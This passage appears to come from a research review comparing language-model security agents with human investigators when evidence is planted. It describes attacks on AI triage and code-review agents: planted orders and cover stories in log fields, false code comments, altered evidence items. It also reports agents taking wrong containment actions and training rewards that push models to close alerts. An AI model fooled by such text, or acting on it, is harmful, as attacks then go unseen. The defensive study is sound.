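A model counted as detecting an attack scenario if it flagged any chunk of it, and most of these scenarios had several chunks. A model that flagged 80% of all chunks at random would detect nearly all ten attacks, so the two Gemini models' perfect detection scores are weak evidence that they can recognize attacks.

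A model's accuracy could vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 identified all seven thefts when looking for files that someone had copied out of a system, the task closest to the finance case, and raised three false alarms in about 76,000 log lines. It also raised three false alarms when looking for connections that gave an attacker control of other machines, but found only 2 of 24.

In both benchmarks the models had to find attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured what happens when a model can also close alerts. The study simulated a company network based on Google's published descriptions of its own network. For each alert, a model received up to 25 of the events behind it, along with background such as the employee's role and usual working hours. The model answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", and a benign verdict with at least 70%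 confidence closed the alert.

When nothing had been planted, Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31. An attack can raise several alerts, so closing one does not always hide the attack. But of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, 12 had no open alert after Gemini 4's verdicts, and 17 had none after flash-lite's.

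Both models also closed about 90% of the false alarms, as security teams want them to. A closure by Gemini 4 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.5, in favour of a harmless explanation. That is about as weak as the evidence from the single maintenance ticket in the worked example, where 30% of thieves would plant one.

### Names and sequences that look guilty

Some of these errors seem to come from superficial features of the logs. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of their five models had raised. In 18, the models' written reasoning relied heavily on the names of programs, scripts or scheduled tasks. In 17, it relied on the sequence of events, such as which program had started which. One false alarm involved a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which ran a file whose name suggested it deleted security archives. Gemini 2.5 Pro called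 the running of this task "the most damning evidence".

If a suspicious name can make routine work look like an attack, a thief might be able to make an attack look routine by choosing an innocent-sounding name. The scheduled job in the finance case has a name much like those of the real backup jobs.

This is an inference from the error analysis. Anand and colleagues did not test it by renaming the files and running the models again. They also studied only false alarms, and the models may have relied on names just as often in the cases they classified correctly. Names are legitimate evidence too, since a program called "clear_logs" probably does clear logs. In 4 of the 19 cases, the researchers thought the activity was hard to classify without knowing more about the organisation. The activity in those cases included switching off integrity checks, which some security teams would want to hear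 about.

Shared errors were also a small minority of the false alarms. Only one or two models raised each of the other 350, and the researchers did not analyse the reasoning behind those in the same way.

### Cover stories in the logs

Canale also used the simulated network to test planted text, first with orders and then without them. In the first experiment, Canale put fixed text in fields that an attacker can fill in, and ran each case with and without it. The text ordered the model to classify the activity as benign, or imitated such an order. When the text was in every such field of the attack's own events, flash-lite closed one attack because of it and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none. The forged administrator's note that Pandey and Bhujang used was far more successful, but against a much weaker model.

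In the second experiment, another language model acted as the attacker. It wrote text for the same kinds of fields, saw only the verdict, and tried again if the case stayed open. The texts that worked presented the activity as approved or routine work, much as the maintenance ticket does, and contained no instructions.

| Model | Attacks closed with nothing added | Remaining attacks closed after one attempt | After four attempts | After eight attempts |
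|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% | Not tested |

This is the closest published test to the finance case, and it suggests that a cover story can work when an order fails. But the percentages come from small samples. The 17% for Gemini 4, for example, is 4 attacks out of 24.

Some of the closures may also have been due to chance. In the first experiment, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the planted text. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of closing the case by accident, 57% of cases would close within eight attempts, which is almost exactly flash-lite's result. This assumption is pessimistic because accidental changes can go in either direction and repeated attempts on one case are not independent. The rates after a single attempt, 22% and 17%, are better evidence of a real effect.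 A comparison with neutral text of the same length would have shown how many closures were due to chance.

This attack would also be harder for a real thief, who may never find out whether an agent closed an alert, whereas the simulated attacker learned each verdict. Most attempts failed, with flash-lite calling the case malicious in 85% of them and Gemini 4 in 81%, so a thief who kept trying would leave a series of alerts that an analyst could connect.

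However, the models had only the selected events and some background, and could not check the cover stories by looking up a ticket or asking a colleague. An agent with those options might do better if it used them.

Canale tested two safeguards that do not depend on the model recognising a lie. Under a stricter rule, the model could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and an earlier stage had given the alert a moderate risk score. The rule cut the attacker's success rate within eight attempts from 56% to 30% for flash-lite, and within four attempts from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4.

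The second safeguard was a complete system that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. It also passed suspicion along the links between accounts, devices and programs, so that one attack tended to raise alerts in several places. The attacker targeted one alert in each of seven attacks and got Gemini 4 to close it in two, but both of those attacks had another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the earlier calculation that separately controlled sources are stronger evidence than several records one person could have written.

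### Comments that vouch for code

A programmer's comment may also mislead a software reviewer by claiming that somebody has already checked the code. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one security flaw. The models reviewed every program once without comments and again with comments claiming that a security team had approved the program or that another system made it safe.

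The comments had no statistically significant effect on any model. Without them, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws, and the three open-weight models found 53% to 72%. With them, the models' detection rates changed by between −4 and +5 percentage points. Across all eight models, the commented version led to 48 misses of flaws found in the bare code and 53 detections of flaws missed there.

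The main type of comment mixed claims with instructions. Thornton's published example is a claim that the code has passed an audit, followed by an instruction not to flag it. The experiment is therefore evidence that the claim and the instruction failed together, but it cannot show what the claim would have done alone.

The scoring may also have missed some cases where a model was deceived. A response counted as finding the flaw if it contained one of several keywords, so a model that mentioned the flaw but dismissed it could still get credit. Thornton checked 14 responses to the more elaborate comments and found one that only repeated the comment. Every program contained a flaw, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

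Other studies of code review found much larger effects when the attacker could adapt. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that false descriptions of a code change succeeded in 35% of cases against GitHub Copilot and in 88% against Claude Code, where the attacker could refine the description. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) revised false comments in response to the reviewing systems' explanations and succeeded more than 90% of the time against four systems. Those systems ran on small or old models such as GPT-4o, and an attack counted as a success if any one of up to 60 attempts worked.

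Thornton wrote all the comments in advance and tested each model on each program once per condition, so the experiment is closer to an attack by someone who has only one chance. The studies that allowed repeated attempts show what a determined attacker can eventually achieve, for example by practising on a copy of the same product.

Models that resist false comments may still be misled by other material. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes an attack that uses benign-looking context instead of deceptive comments. In *Adversarial deception*, a test by the security company Cloudflare, the amount of harmless code affected detection more than what the comments claimed. Models detected only 12% to 18% of malicious files larger than 3 megabytes, whatever the comments contained. This resembles the effect of distractors more than the effect of a false explanation.

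There is also reason to expect better results on code than on logs, because a reviewing model can compare the comment with the flawed code itself. The agent in the finance case sees a transfer that would look the same in a backup and in a theft, so it has to find the contradicting evidence elsewhere.

### A single altered item

In *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, Wilson altered one item of evidence per trial for an agent that triages alerts. A single field under an attacker's control was enough to change a verdict. The agent's reasoning stayed coherent, so an analyst reading such a report would see nothing wrong. Wilson concludes that security teams should start by monitoring alerts that agents close silently.

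The abstract gives no success rates, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how often. It also does not specify whether the altered fields contained instructions. Some may have, because Wilson describes the agent's weakness as an inability to distinguish evidence from instructions.

In the best-known forensic example, Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a note made to look like the output of an automated picture classifier. The note labelled the animals as triceratopses and contained an instruction to disregard the earlier label. An examiner then asked a small local model, Gemma 4 12B, whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos. The model answered no and cited the note as its reason.

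This was a single run, and Breitinger and colleagues say that their runs provide no measurement. The note combined a false claim with an order, so the run cannot show which one the model acted on. The model's answer also revealed the note, so an attentive examiner could have opened the photographs and seen the mistake.

The model could not do the same because the software connecting it to the case returned every file, including the pictures, as text. When the researchers gave it a tool for viewing images, it reported that the note contradicted the pictures. The tool did not help the other model they tried it with. For the first model, at least, the failure depended as much on the missing tool as on its tendency to believe the note.

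In wider informal testing, the outcome often depended on whether the model found the note. Larger models were fooled less often. Breitinger and colleagues suggest that the attack works best on a model capable enough to find the note but not to recognise the deception.

### Needless containment

An agent that can act can also do harm by being too suspicious. In *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), the agent investigates an attack in progress and can take containment actions (disconnecting a computer, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account). Each episode lasts up to 15 steps, and the attacker continues until the agent contains the attack. Barnes ran four models on 40 episodes each.

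| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of containing episodes with a wrong one | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated and GPT-5.2 as uncalibrated. But the fourth column (which can be calculated from the two before it) shows that Sonnet 4.5 was not much more accurate when it acted. It made fewer mistakes mainly because it acted less often. Every episode contained a real attack, so Sonnet 4.5 also left the attack uncontained in at least 37.5% of episodes, and Barnes's scoring did not penalise this.

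When the models acted, they identified and contained the real threat, but then contained other targets too, with somewhat less than one wrong action for every two right ones. In roughly half or more of their actions, they had not first retrieved trustworthy evidence about the target.

Every episode contained planted orders, so the test cannot separate the effect of the planted text from a general eagerness to act. In 15% to 25% of episodes, depending on the model, the agent used a detail that had appeared only in the most effective kind of planted text. Wrong containments were far more common, so the orders probably do not explain most of them. The prompt may have contributed, because it listed every containment tool with examples of its use.

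### Dismissal or alarm

The models usually erred towards dismissal when they triaged alerts and could close them, and towards alarm when they had to look for signs of an attack or had tools for stopping one. These results therefore do not show a general bias towards assuming innocence or guilt. The studies also used different models and data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the task.

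The test by Tsegai and colleagues is among the clearest cases of a tendency to dismiss alerts. They tested five ways of organising an investigation, which missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of attack alerts. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, but the five escalated only 8.5% to 14.0% of alerts.

This result is less alarming given the makeup of the sample. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed web requests, which an attacker had caused by scanning a site for weaknesses. Neither rule fired on harmless activity in the sample, so a program that escalated only those two kinds of alert would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents did much worse, but they saw one alert at a time, and a single failed web request is weak evidence of an attack. Their results could be quite different on a theft.

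The balance between missed attacks and false alarms can change a great deal within one study. Tsegai and colleagues built a system on the same model that required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and had a separate agent challenge each proposed verdict. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 11 of 1,022 harmless ones. When Canale let flash-lite look up events itself instead of giving it a prepared selection, the share of all attacks that still had an open alert rose from 30% to 47%, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

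The wording of the prompt also affects results. Canale's prompt told the models that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, which may have encouraged them to close alerts. Anand and colleagues wrote a second version of their prompts that described attackers' behaviour more precisely and named common sources of false alarms. The new version improved most results, mainly by reducing false alarms, and often without losing any detections. On the alert task, however, it improved Llama 4 Maverick's results but worsened Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

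Training can also push a model towards dismissal. Canale trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for its verdicts. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and sending it for review earned nothing. Closing an attack cost 1 point, while sending it for review earned half a point. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the expected rewards are:

- closing the alert: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1 = 1 − 2p
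- sending it for review: p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing an alert earns more reward than escalating it whenever p, the probability of an attack, is below 40%, so a model that maximised this reward would close an alert that had a one-in-three chance of being an attack. If a missed theft is twenty times as bad as a needless escalation, as in the earlier example, the threshold should be just under 5%.

Before this stage of training, the model closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had never seen. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. The incentive may not fully explain the increase, because a fivefold penalty for closing an attack helped in one run but not in another. In a version trained on every type of attack, the same stage reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%.

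How readily an agent acts on alerts affects what a deceiver can gain. A planted ticket with a false backup story helps a thief most when the agent is undecided, and doesn't help at all if the agent would have closed the alert anyway. If an agent acts too readily, someone could instead plant records that make a harmless computer look compromised, so that the agent disconnects it. Barnes's planted orders come closest to testing this, but none of these studies planted incriminating records without orders.

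The tests of cover stories and false comments also left out harmless cases, so they do not measure how often a model correctly dismisses a false alarm when the same reassurance is true.

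## How human examiners and analysts do

A human analyst might believe the maintenance ticket too. But most experiments on human examiners have kept the evidence the same and varied what the examiners heard about the case beforehand.

### One disk image and four versions of the story

Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same evidence file. It contained what an ordinary work computer would hold, including documents, emails, chats and browsing records. All the examiners learned that someone had leaked confidential information. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* and Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* describe what happened next. A control group heard nothing more, and each of the other three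 groups heard one further detail:

- The suspect had confessed ("strong guilt").
- The suspect had sided with the workers in a dispute over wages, which suggested a motive ("weak guilt").
- The police thought that someone had framed the suspect ("innocence").

Sunde and Dror compared how many of 11 traces in the file each examiner found. None of the traces was complex, but nobody found all 11. About two thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, and a quarter found four or fewer. The innocence group found the fewest and the weak-guilt group the most. The group that heard about the confession found about as many as the control group.

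All the traces were really there, so the worry is that examiners who expected innocence missed more of them. A thief who plants a maintenance ticket hopes for the same effect, since an investigator who expects a harmless explanation may search less carefully. However, we can't tell from a count of traces whether the innocence group searched less or saw the same items and thought them unimportant.

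Oddly, a hint of a motive had more effect than a confession. Perhaps a confession makes further searching seem unnecessary, or perhaps the control group already suspected guilt because the case was about a leak. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The result may also be partly due to chance, since each group had only about 13 examiners if the four were roughly equal in size.

Examiners who had heard the same story and opened the same file also disagreed substantially about what it contained, and they varied in how they interpreted what they found. Sunde and Dror measured consistency within each group on a scale where 0.80 or more is strong and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. The highest score was 0.51, for what the confession group observed, and the next was 0.44, for the innocence group.

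This makes it hard to give a human error rate to compare a model against. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to test digital examiners more broadly. The Innocence Project's *Public Comment on NISTIR 8354 Draft* (2022) notes that too few took part to support meaningful conclusions, although those who did could answer difficult questions.

### Background information in other forensic fields

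In fingerprint comparison, emotional images and stories about a crime made people more likely to report that an ambiguous print from the scene matched a suspect's, even when it did not.

A drug test seems less open to this, because the analyst only has to compare a number with a cut-off. In *The effect of contextual information on decision-making in forensic toxicology*, Hamnett and Dror gave 58 students opiate screening results from five deaths. Samples with a reading below 0.63 needed a second test, and those with a reading above it were negative. Thirty-two students saw only the numbers, and the other 26 also read about the circumstances of each death.

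In the four clear cases, 6% to 12.5% of the students without background answered wrongly, compared with 15% to 19% of those with it. Accuracy fell even where the background supported the correct answer. That looks more like distraction than persuasion, since a student who followed the background story would have done better in those cases.

The fifth reading was 0.67, just on the negative side, and the background suggested that the dead person used heroin. Here the errors did follow the background. The share of students who wrongly called for a second test rose from 9% to 30%, though that is only about three people and eight people. The share who were unsure fell from 21% to 11%. The students were third-year undergraduates, so the results may not apply to working toxicologists.

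Arguably, a history of heroin use makes opiates more likely and a good investigator should take it into account, but somebody later in the case will probably do so too. If the analyst lets the history turn a borderline reading into a positive one, and a coroner then weighs that reading together with the history, the history counts twice. An agent could make the same mistake in the finance case if it read an ambiguous log entry as part of a backup because of the ticket, and then cited the entry as independent support for the ticket.

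In a second experiment, 53 students from the same course chose which drug tests to run. The circumstances of each death were the same for everyone, but some students also learned the person's age and ethnicity. Those students tended to choose tests for medicines when the person was old and tests for illegal drugs when the person was young. There was no correct set of tests, so the choices could not be scored for accuracy, but they show that an expectation can determine which evidence is produced, much as an agent's search terms determine which records it sees.

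Hamnett and Dror cite similar effects of background information in DNA analysis, handwriting comparison, bullet comparison and several other fields. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, and even strong background information, such as the confession in Sunde and Dror's experiment, can make little difference.

### The argument that analysts are less biased than their reputation

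Some psychologists think people have exaggerated how biased intelligence analysts are. In one survey, 113 British analysts reported how often they used various strategies at six stages of their work. Trainers and managers had already classified each strategy as deliberate or intuitive, without telling the analysts. The analysts reported using deliberate strategies more often at three stages: establishing what a customer needed, processing data and communicating conclusions. At the other three stages, they reported using both kinds about equally.

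Those other stages were planning, obtaining data and interpreting results, which include the points where misleading evidence would do most of its damage. Such surveys also record what people believe they do or think they should do, and an analyst who stops searching too early may not realize it.

An experiment tested which evidence 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets used when choosing between hypotheses. Each participant completed four short tasks, each with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence laid out in a table. The researchers designed two of the tasks so that a participant's choice would show which evidence they had used. On this measure, 66% weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% used only supporting evidence and 15% used only opposing evidence.

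The other two tasks tested whether participants took account of how credible each item was. When the researchers changed the credibility ratings to favour the other hypothesis, 83% of the participants who had chosen the first hypothesis switched. Nearly all of those who had weighed both supporting and opposing evidence switched, compared with 73% of those who had used only supporting evidence and 33% of those who had used only opposing evidence.

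These results are good evidence against the idea that analysts usually count only the evidence that supports their favourite explanation. They are much less informative about planted evidence. The table already showed whether each item was consistent with each hypothesis, and in the credibility tasks it also included a credibility rating. The maintenance ticket has no such rating, and the main difficulty is deciding how far to trust it. The participants also received all their evidence at once, so the experiment could not show whether they would have searched for it one-sidedly.

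Their stated probabilities were less impressive. If exactly one of two hypotheses must be true, the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but 92% of the participants gave figures that did not, and most of these totaled more than 100%. For example, an analyst might call a backup 60% likely and a theft 55% likely. Researchers comparing how confident people and models are will have to account for such answers before calculating how much a ticket changed anyone's confidence.

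### Professionals facing deliberate deception

The best evidence on how security professionals respond to deception comes from experiments that reverse the usual roles, with defenders trying to mislead attackers. The attackers are red-teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses. The defenders place fake machines, called decoys, among the real ones.

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a small initial pilot in which one team of three red-teamers attacked a working research network on four occasions, about six months apart. On the first occasion, the team did not know that the network contained decoys. Decoys made up 19% of the machines but received 83% of the attacks, and when these attacks failed, the team blamed its own typing or its tools.

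On the third occasion, the researchers told the team that the network contained decoys when it had none. The team spent a long time looking for them, identified some real machines as decoys "with very high confidence", and never concluded that there were none. The result is weak evidence about professionals in general, because the team had only three people and they had already met decoys twice, but it shows how a warning can create false suspicions.

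The Tularosa Study was much larger. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) covers 123 professional red-teamers who each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network. The network had 50 real machines, plus 50 decoys for half of the groups. The decoys answered scans much as real machines would, but every attack on them failed. Some participants with decoys and some without read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

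| Group | People | Successful attacks reported, average | Detected attempts to use a well-known exploit on real machines, average | People who copied valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes than those who did not. The difference in the number of files copied fell just short of statistical significance. Of the commands that named a target's address, 52% included a decoy's address. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

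The warning had a mixed effect on speed. Warned participants took an average of 175 minutes to aim the most popular attack tool at a real machine, and unwarned ones took 129, but this difference may be due to chance. Among those who faced decoys, the warned group touched its first decoy after 12 minutes and the unwarned group after 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. One of these participants later wrote that this had probably wasted a lot of time.

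Participants also judged their own performance less accurately. In the group that faced decoys without a warning, equal numbers of people described the network as secure and as insecure, although it had the same weaknesses as the other groups' networks. The group that faced decoys with a warning made the least progress, but only 24% of its final reports described more failures than successes, compared with 27% in the group that faced no deception. The researchers suggest that the warning gave people an excuse not to regard failed attacks as their own failures.

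Decoys and warnings each increased participants' reported confusion. In a related study of a two-day experiment with red-teamers, *Frustration, Confusion, Surprise, Confidence, And Self-Doubt* (Gutzwiller, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) found that a lack of progress affected four of the five states in its title. Low confidence may therefore be a reaction to failing rather than a sign that someone has noticed the deception.

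The warning did not make people good at recognising decoys. According to Ferguson-Walter, warned participants who faced decoys misidentified 45% more machines than unwarned ones. These errors included mistaking real machines for decoys and getting an operating system wrong. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys during the day, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. The participant reported, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy).

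Decoys without a warning are misleading deception, as defined earlier, because the attacker believes that a fake machine is real. A vague warning is closer to ambiguity-increasing deception. Combining decoys with a warning had the largest effect on several measures, so telling investigators that some evidence may be false could slow them down without helping them find out which. Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, even though some participants blamed their failures on deception that did not exist.

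The decoys doubled the number of machines participants had to scan and sort through, which may have caused part of the slowdown even without deception. A comparison group given 50 extra machines that were real but useless would have separated the two effects. The Moonraker Study, which Ferguson-Walter also describes, used other kinds of deception, including false responses to commands. Fewer participants completed their task, and those who did took longer.

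### People and models given the same material

No published study appears to have given professional investigators and language models the same case with the same planted artifacts. In the closest experiment, by Shah and Ozgur, one false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy far more than people's. But few people took part, and they answered questions from a collection of articles rather than investigating a suspect. GPT-5 was also much less accurate than they were before the researchers added the false article.

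*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) compares people and models on a related task, adapted from a detective board game, in which evidence arrives piece by piece and players answer in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, the best models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. About half of the gain came with the arrival of reasoning models, which were better than people at drawing conclusions early in a case, when there was little evidence. Models did worse on longer cases.

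The game's clues lead to a solution its designers intended, and nobody has tried to mislead the player as a thief would. The results suggest that a good 2026 model should be able to follow the evidence in the finance case as well as most people, but they don't show whether it would trust the ticket more than people would.

*PRISON* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on a different task. A hundred crowd workers read a scenario and a sentence from it, and judged whether the sentence showed a particular criminal trait, such as a readiness to manipulate others. Their majority votes scored 73.1%, and the models scored 42.5%. A single person might have scored lower, because majority voting can remove individual mistakes. The models are also old now, and judging someone's character from a sentence differs from testing an alibi.

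*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) asked psychologists, psychiatrists and language models the same questions. The questions were based on those that experts answer for Polish disability boards, and were designed to reveal anchoring. As the title indicates, the models shared some of the experts' faults, even though nobody had planted anything in the cases.

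*Optional Traps* (2026) runs a similar decoy experiment on models, testing attacking agents with ordinary fake machines and a false login, but no hidden instructions. It has no human group, and its network is not the one the red-teamers attacked, so its results can't be compared directly with theirs.

### Obstacles to a comparison

Background stories and planted artifacts come from different sources. The examiners in Sunde and Dror's experiment heard about the case from the people who had given them the job, so they had some reason to trust it. They could not inspect a confession in the file, whereas an agent finds the maintenance ticket among the evidence and can look up who opened it. Brown and colleagues found that a false expert verdict swayed a model less when it appeared in the record under review than when it appeared in the operator's instructions. If people similarly discount what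 they find in the record, experiments with background stories exaggerate how easily a planted record would mislead them.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Suppose one examiner in the finance case finds four traces, including the login with a stolen password, and concludes it was a theft. Another finds nine traces but misses the login and concludes it was a backup. The second examiner would score higher on Sunde and Dror's count of traces but lower on a test that scores verdicts. Red-teamers don't give a verdict, so their results measure wasted effort.

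There is also no obvious way to equalise effort between human analysts and AI agents. The Tularosa participants had one day for work that more than half of them said usually takes a week or longer. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, GPT-5 left most of its allowed tool calls unused. An agent works faster than an analyst, so it would read far more in the same hour, and limiting both to the same number of searches would remove that advantage.

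Average error rates also do not show how often errors coincide. If two examiners each independently miss a trace half the time, both will miss it a quarter of the time. Two copies of one model may miss it together, as happened in the repeated runs on Twitter rumours. A company that replaces ten analysts with one model could therefore have a lower average error rate and still be easier to attack, because a cover story that works once may work every time. Human errors are not fully independent either, since a shared background story can bias every examiner in the same direction.

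Researchers could compare analysts and agents directly by giving them the same cases and tools, with the ticket absent, genuine or forged, and recording their verdicts, their confidence and which records they opened. Suppose analysts wrongly dismiss 30% of thefts without a forged ticket and 50% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 93 analysts in each group if each analyst judged a single case. Giving each analyst several cases would reduce that number, but an analyst who judged the same case twice would remember it, unlike a model that starts afresh each time.

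## Analysis of competing hypotheses and its trials with people

Intelligence agencies teach analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure meant to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed ACH and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer thought that most analysts choose a likely answer by intuition, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does, overlooking that much of the same evidence also fits other answers.

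Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, trace the spread of structured techniques to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. A 2004 US law made these techniques compulsory in intelligence work, although hardly anyone had tested them.

### The eight steps

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, ideally with a group of people from different backgrounds. More than about seven may be unmanageable.
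2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that is missing but should be there.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark it as consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant to it.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
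5. Work down each column and try to disprove that hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. List future observations that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Step 5 gives little weight to supporting evidence because an analyst can compile a long list of it for almost any reasonable hypothesis. Evidence that clearly contradicts a hypothesis is harder to find and more useful.

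### The finance case in a matrix

Suppose an investigator considers four explanations for the transfer, and the ticket names Lind, the engineer whose badge had left the building. In this matrix, neither the insider nor the ordinary intruder planted any evidence.

| Evidence | Real backup | Insider | Intruder | Intruder who planted signs of a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to an outside address at 2:10 | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
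| Maintenance ticket | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Job named like a backup | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Chat message about a new provider | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Badge log puts Lind outside | Inconsistent | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Consistent |
| **Inconsistencies** | **1** | **3** | **3** | **0** |

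The first row drops out at step 4 because the transfer fits every explanation. The ticket counts against an ordinary intruder, because real maintenance would have had to fall on the same night by chance, but not against an intruder who wrote the ticket.

If the investigator never thinks of the hypothesis in the last column, the backup hypothesis wins, with one inconsistency against three for each kind of theft. The investigator has followed the procedure correctly but reached the conclusion the thief wanted. Each further record the thief plants adds one inconsistency to the theft hypotheses and none to the backup hypothesis.

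With the last column included, the planted evidence hypothesis ranks first, with no inconsistencies. But this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an intruder who plants records could have produced almost anything that suggests a backup. If the backup was real and Lind had swapped shifts without updating the ticket, the matrix would be the same. The list of hypotheses is still incomplete, since an insider could have planted the records.

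### Heuer's advice on deception

Heuer anticipated that the matrix might lack a column for deception. The chapter distinguishes a disproved hypothesis, which has evidence against it, from an unproven one, which has no evidence for it. Deception is often unproven, because people who deceive well leave few signs of it. Heuer therefore advises analysts to keep the possibility open until they have disproved it, or at least until a systematic search has found no sign of it.

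The chapter's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was hiding preparations for a test, then asked whether they could expect to see any evidence if it were true. He argues this in hindsight, and it does not show that analysts using ACH would have thought of the hypothesis.

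Heuer also suggests rating how easily each item could have been faked and who had a reason to fake it. At step 6, he tells the analyst to consider the deceiver's motive, opportunity and means, and what the deceiver stood to lose and gain. In the finance case, this would lead the investigator to ask who could write in both the ticket system and the chat.

Such ratings do not make up for a missing hypothesis. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used the scoring of a common ACH program. An inconsistent item of high relevance counts as −2 if its credibility is high and −1 if it is low. Suppose the investigator gives the three backup records low credibility and the badge log high credibility. Without the last column, the backup scores −2 and each kind of theft scores −3, so the backup still ranks first.

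The investigator also needs evidence that could count against planting. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes that investigators of computer incidents use ACH to identify evidence that would decisively disprove a hypothesis, and then look for it. In the finance case, a manager's confirmation that the company had ordered the transfer would count strongly against the hypothesis in the last column.

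### What counting leaves out

The most basic objection to ACH is that its count ignores how likely each hypothesis was at the start. The invented figures from earlier sections show how much this matters. A real backup leaves all three records 51.2% of the time, 30% of thieves plant all three, and the badge log clashes with 10% of genuine tickets and 50% of planted ones. The calculation can ignore thieves who plant nothing, because they are very unlikely to have all three records by chance.

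With even odds between a benign explanation and theft:

- real backup: 0.50 × 0.512 × 0.10 = 0.0256
- planted records: 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.075
- probability of a real backup: 0.0256 ÷ 0.1006 ≈ 25%

With odds of 4.5 to 1 in favour of a benign explanation, as in the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used:

- real backup: 0.818 × 0.512 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0419
- planted records: 0.182 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 0.0273
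- probability of a real backup: 0.0419 ÷ 0.0692 ≈ 61%

The matrix stays the same even when the more likely explanation changes. An investigator who always included the last column and trusted the count would treat many real backups with untidy paperwork as thefts.

Counting also discards much of the strength of the evidence. Mandel and colleagues describe a hypothesis that four items strongly support and one strongly contradicts. It scores −2 and loses to a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction, which scores −1. Small differences in how analysts use the scale can also reverse a result. Suppose five items are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A, for a score of −5, and three are somewhat more inconsistent with hypothesis B. An analyst who rates each of those three −2 gives B a score of −6 and prefers A, while an analyst who rates each −1 gives B −3 and prefers B.

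The idea of testing hypotheses by trying to refute them comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Mandel and colleagues argue that ACH misapplies it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a single item of evidence rarely refutes a claim about a particular event.

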